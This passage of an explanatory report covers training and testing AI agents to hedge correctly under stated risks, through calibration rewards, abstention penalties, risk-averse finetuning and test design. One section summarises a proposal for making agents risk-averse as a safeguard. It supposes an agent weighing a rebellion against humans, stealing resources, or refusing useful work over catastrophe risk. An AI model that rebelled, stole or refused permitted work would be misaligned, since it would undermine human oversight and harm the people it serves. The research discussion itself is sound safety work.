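The decision rule carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models trained on short answers, the rate of acting against stated beliefs differed by no more than 3 percentage points between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Beliefs shifted two to three times as much on the unfamiliar datasets, though.

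New payoff structures were harder. A model that had seen bets in training did better on trading contracts than one that had seen neither. When both wordings of a structure were missing from training, three of the six models trained to reason did worse than their untrained versions did when prompted to reason. The models had apparently tied some calculations to particular wordings. A company that trains an agent on insurance decisions should therefore not assume that the agent will handle trades.

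The researchers also tested whether models could detect when they lacked the information to decide. In half the cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model was then supposed to report its probability, name any missing cost and decline to choose. Before training, models giving short answers scored below the 50% they would have got by always answering that nothing was missing.

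Training nearly solved that problem, but models trained to do both jobs in one short answer still chose wrongly in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore linked two trained models, one that checks for missing costs and one that only makes decisions on the complete cases it receives from the first. The pair got 88% to 99% of all cases right from start to finish, the best result for five of the six base models. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) suggests that models decide badly under stated risks because they struggle to combine several skills in one task, which may explain why splitting the work helps.

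These measures test coherence rather than accuracy, so a model that reports 1% for a real risk of 10%, and acts on the 1%, passes both. The study also used no threshold below 9%, so it doesn't show whether the trained models could handle a threshold of 2%, which the clinic's original costs require.

### Penalising wrong answers

An agent that answers questions can hedge by saying "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for such an answer. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is only 1%. Developers who select and tune models by these scores therefore favour models that guess.

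Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is RiskEval's scoring rule with the penalty set so that the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 3 points for a target of 75% and 9 points for a target of 90%. A tester can compare accuracy and error rates at several targets to see whether the model's behaviour is calibrated, without asking it for a probability.

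Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 factual questions and scoring equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the penalty rose, unlike the models in RiskEval, which hardly responded to penalties. But they still did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

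The study also shows how scoring affects which precautions developers adopt. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, which gives developers a reason to reject the precaution. When the questions stated the scoring rule, it improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, abstaining makes no sense, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

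Training with such penalties has been less successful so far. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This creates the same incentives on a different scale. They compared four versions of the training, running each three times, and found no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might still work.

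### Rewarding accurate confidence

The usual reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model knew the answer or guessed, which encourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The reward is

1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

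If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

Some other penalties would spoil this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, a model earns 0 for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. It earns −0.31 on average for giving an answer with a 30% chance of being right and reporting 30% confidence. Training would therefore favor the answer that is certain to be wrong.

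Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. On similar questions, the calibration error was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one, at almost the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the ordinary one and 0.40 before training. That improvement still leaves a typical gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which is far too large for decisions with a threshold of 2%.

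The squared penalty is also weak at extreme probabilities. Reporting q when the truth is p reduces the expected reward by (q − p)². If the clinic's true risk is 3% and the agent reports 1%, the agent loses only 0.0004 per forecast. But at the clinic's original cost of 50 for a missing drug, the low forecast leads the agent to skip a reserve it should order, raising the clinic's expected cost by 0.53 a month. A trainer who cares about such decisions should therefore also score forecasts by the cost of the choices they lead to.

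### Leaving the choice to a fixed rule

If a model gives useful probabilities, a program outside it can choose the action by using past records to correct the model's probability and then applying the threshold. In RiskEval, the researchers applied the threshold rule themselves and got better results than most of the models' choices did.

Terven and colleagues tested a version of this alongside their reinforcement learning. They left the model that wrote the answers unchanged and trained a separate scorer to judge whether each answer was correct. After calibrating the scorer on 500 other questions, they released an answer only if its estimated chance of being correct was above the threshold. They compared this with a filter that used the original model's calibrated judgement. The table combines results for thresholds of 65% and 85% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

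| Method | Questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter using the original model's judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained scorer | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The scorer answered more questions and got fewer of them wrong. On a second question set, NQ-Open, it again beat the filter but scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The researchers had calibrated it only on TriviaQA, and a fixed rule cannot make up for probabilities that are wrong on new questions. The scorer also had far more training data than the reinforcement learning runs, so the experiment does not show that a fixed rule is generally better than training the model to choose.

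Managers in a clinic can read a fixed rule, change its costs without retraining anything, and know that the same probability will always lead to the same action. But someone has to list the possible actions and their costs first. An agent that works for hours on a loosely defined task makes many choices that nobody has listed, and it needs to hedge well on those by itself.

### Training against the worst cases

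Training that limits average harm can leave rare, severe failures in place. If 99 responses score 1 for safety and one scores −50, the average is 0.49. A trainer who uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, would see the problem, because the worst five responses average −9.2.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to training from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each response. On the prompts that tended to produce the worst responses, the risk-averse model scored higher on average than all the alternatives it was compared with.

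That method fixes the degree of caution during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that lets its operator choose, at each use, what fraction of responses, counting from the worst, to guard against. During training, the algorithm draws a different fraction for each prompt. A small network estimates the score below which that fraction of responses falls, and the algorithm penalises responses according to how far below that score they fall. This model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each level of caution. Setting the level through the model's internal parameters worked more reliably than describing it in the prompt. The experiments used models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and measured text quality, not decisions with stated costs.

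Rare events are still a problem with CVaR training. If the trainer counts the worst 5% of responses, only about one sample in 20 provides information about them. If a disaster never appears in the samples, the measured CVaR leaves it out.

*Robust reinforcement learning* partly addresses this by training an agent in several simulated worlds and scoring it by its average result in the world where it does worst. A supply failure that happens once in 100 months in the most likely world can happen once in 10 months in another, so the agent encounters it often. As with the robust rules for single decisions, implausibly harsh worlds make the agent hedge too much.

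### The case for risk-averse AI

Some researchers want to train risk aversion into agents as a safeguard in case the agents' goals turn out to be wrong. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make this case in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They propose paying AI agents for their work and training them to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Their example is an agent whose utility from w dollars is

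1 − e^(−0.01w).

It prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Now suppose it has harmful goals and thinks that a rebellion against humans has a 50% chance of winning it unlimited resources. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, it prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

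which holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. A risk-neutral agent with the same beliefs would cooperate only if people offered it nearly all the resources it could win.

Too much risk aversion would also be dangerous. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.08, the agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. So the developer has to keep the agent's risk aversion within a range, though Thornley and MacAskill argue the range is wide.

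They discuss several objections:

- **A very powerful agent may be almost certain that it would win.** Payment would then not deter it. They accept this, but expect weaker agents to come first and to help with safety research.
- **The agent might reason its way out of its caution.** Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything seems absurd. They reply that the agent still maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through inconsistent choices. Repetition does not change its mind either. With this utility function, an agent that rejects a gamble once also rejects any number of independent copies of it.
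- **The agent might refuse useful work that slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe.** Payment reduces this problem but does not remove it, so they advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare.
- **People cannot reward good work that they cannot recognise.** Safety research is an important example. They suggest audits and delayed payment, which help only if someone can eventually judge the work.

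The most serious uncertainty is whether caution learned from small bets would hold when an agent has a chance to seize enormous power. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on hypothetical ones with astronomically high stakes. The best methods raised the share of safe choices from 2% to about 70%. As the researchers acknowledge, an agent that still makes the dangerous choice about 30% of the time is not a reliable safeguard.

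In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character in plain language and trained models to behave as though that description were always in their prompt. On two Qwen models, the best version chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases after the researchers changed the format of the questions, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples in the original format. On two Gemma models, training on worked examples did as well as character training or better. Character training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

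This proposal concerns how an agent values its own resources, not how it should spend a clinic's money. If its personal caution spread to the clinic's orders, it would buy reserves that the clinic does not need. Thornley and MacAskill point out that employers of cautious traders face the same problem and design bonuses to make the traders closer to risk-neutral with the firm's money. In tests by Dhoot and colleagues, trained caution carried over only weakly to a user's money. A developer who wants both kinds of behaviour has to test the agent separately with its own resources and with a user's money.

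### Testing whether the agent hedges correctly

A tester can check an agent by giving it decisions whose right answers follow from the probability and the costs. The simplest check keeps the evidence fixed and changes only the costs. The table shows this check for a patient with a 1% chance of needing the drug, when reserving the drug needlessly costs 1.

| Extra cost of being without the drug | Threshold for ordering | Right choice | Average cost of choosing wrongly |
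|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | no reserve | 0.89 |
| 50 | 2.0% | no reserve | 0.49 |
| 90 | 1.1% | no reserve, barely | 0.09 |
| 110 | 0.9% | reserve, barely | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.5% | reserve | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | reserve | 9.01 |

Half of these cases call for no hedge, so an agent that always orders the reserve fails half the test. It would get a perfect score if the tester included only the last three rows. The tester should report needless hedges and missing hedges separately, because a single error rate can hide a strong bias toward one or the other. Adding up the last column for each agent's mistakes shows how much they matter.

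Cases near the threshold show whether an agent has learned the right degree of caution. Dhoot and colleagues included such cases, and one of the models they tested, Gemma-4-31B, was too cautious on all of them, which its answers to easier questions would not have shown. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave a Qwen model a range of thresholds for answering and found a different error. The model gave its own confidence about one and a half times the weight it should have had relative to the threshold, so it was too cautious when its confidence was low and too ready to answer when its confidence was high.

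The tester should then repeat the decisions with new wordings and with payoff structures that the agent did not see in training. Some versions should place the choice inside a longer task or require the agent to carry it out with a tool. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options from their questions, models trained on such lists often staked their whole budget on the gamble. Other cases should leave out a cost, to check that the agent asks for it or declines to decide. To find the cause of any errors, the tester can ask for the agent's probability estimate before revealing the costs and again when it decides.

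The number of cases depends on the error rate that the operator wants to rule out. If an agent fails at a rate r, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), or about 3/r,

because ln 0.05 is close to −3. An agent with no failures in n trials therefore has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 2%, the tester needs about 150 trials without a failure. Ruling out 1% takes about 300, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the agent fails once, the tester needs 236 trials instead of about 150 to rule out a rate of 2%.

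Testers have to count wrong choices in these trials rather than disasters. If the risk of disaster is 1% a month, an agent that never hedges has a 22% chance of getting through 150 months without one. A tester who counts wrong choices will catch the same agent on the first case that calls for a hedge.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes one case in 150 wordings, the agent may make the same mistake in all of them or in none, so they provide much less evidence than 150 separate cases. The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the test. To rule out a 2% rate of needless hedges and a 2% rate of missing ones, the tester needs about 150 cases that don't call for a hedge and 150 that do. Covering each of the four payoff structures in the study by Yamin and colleagues this way would take about 1,200 cases.
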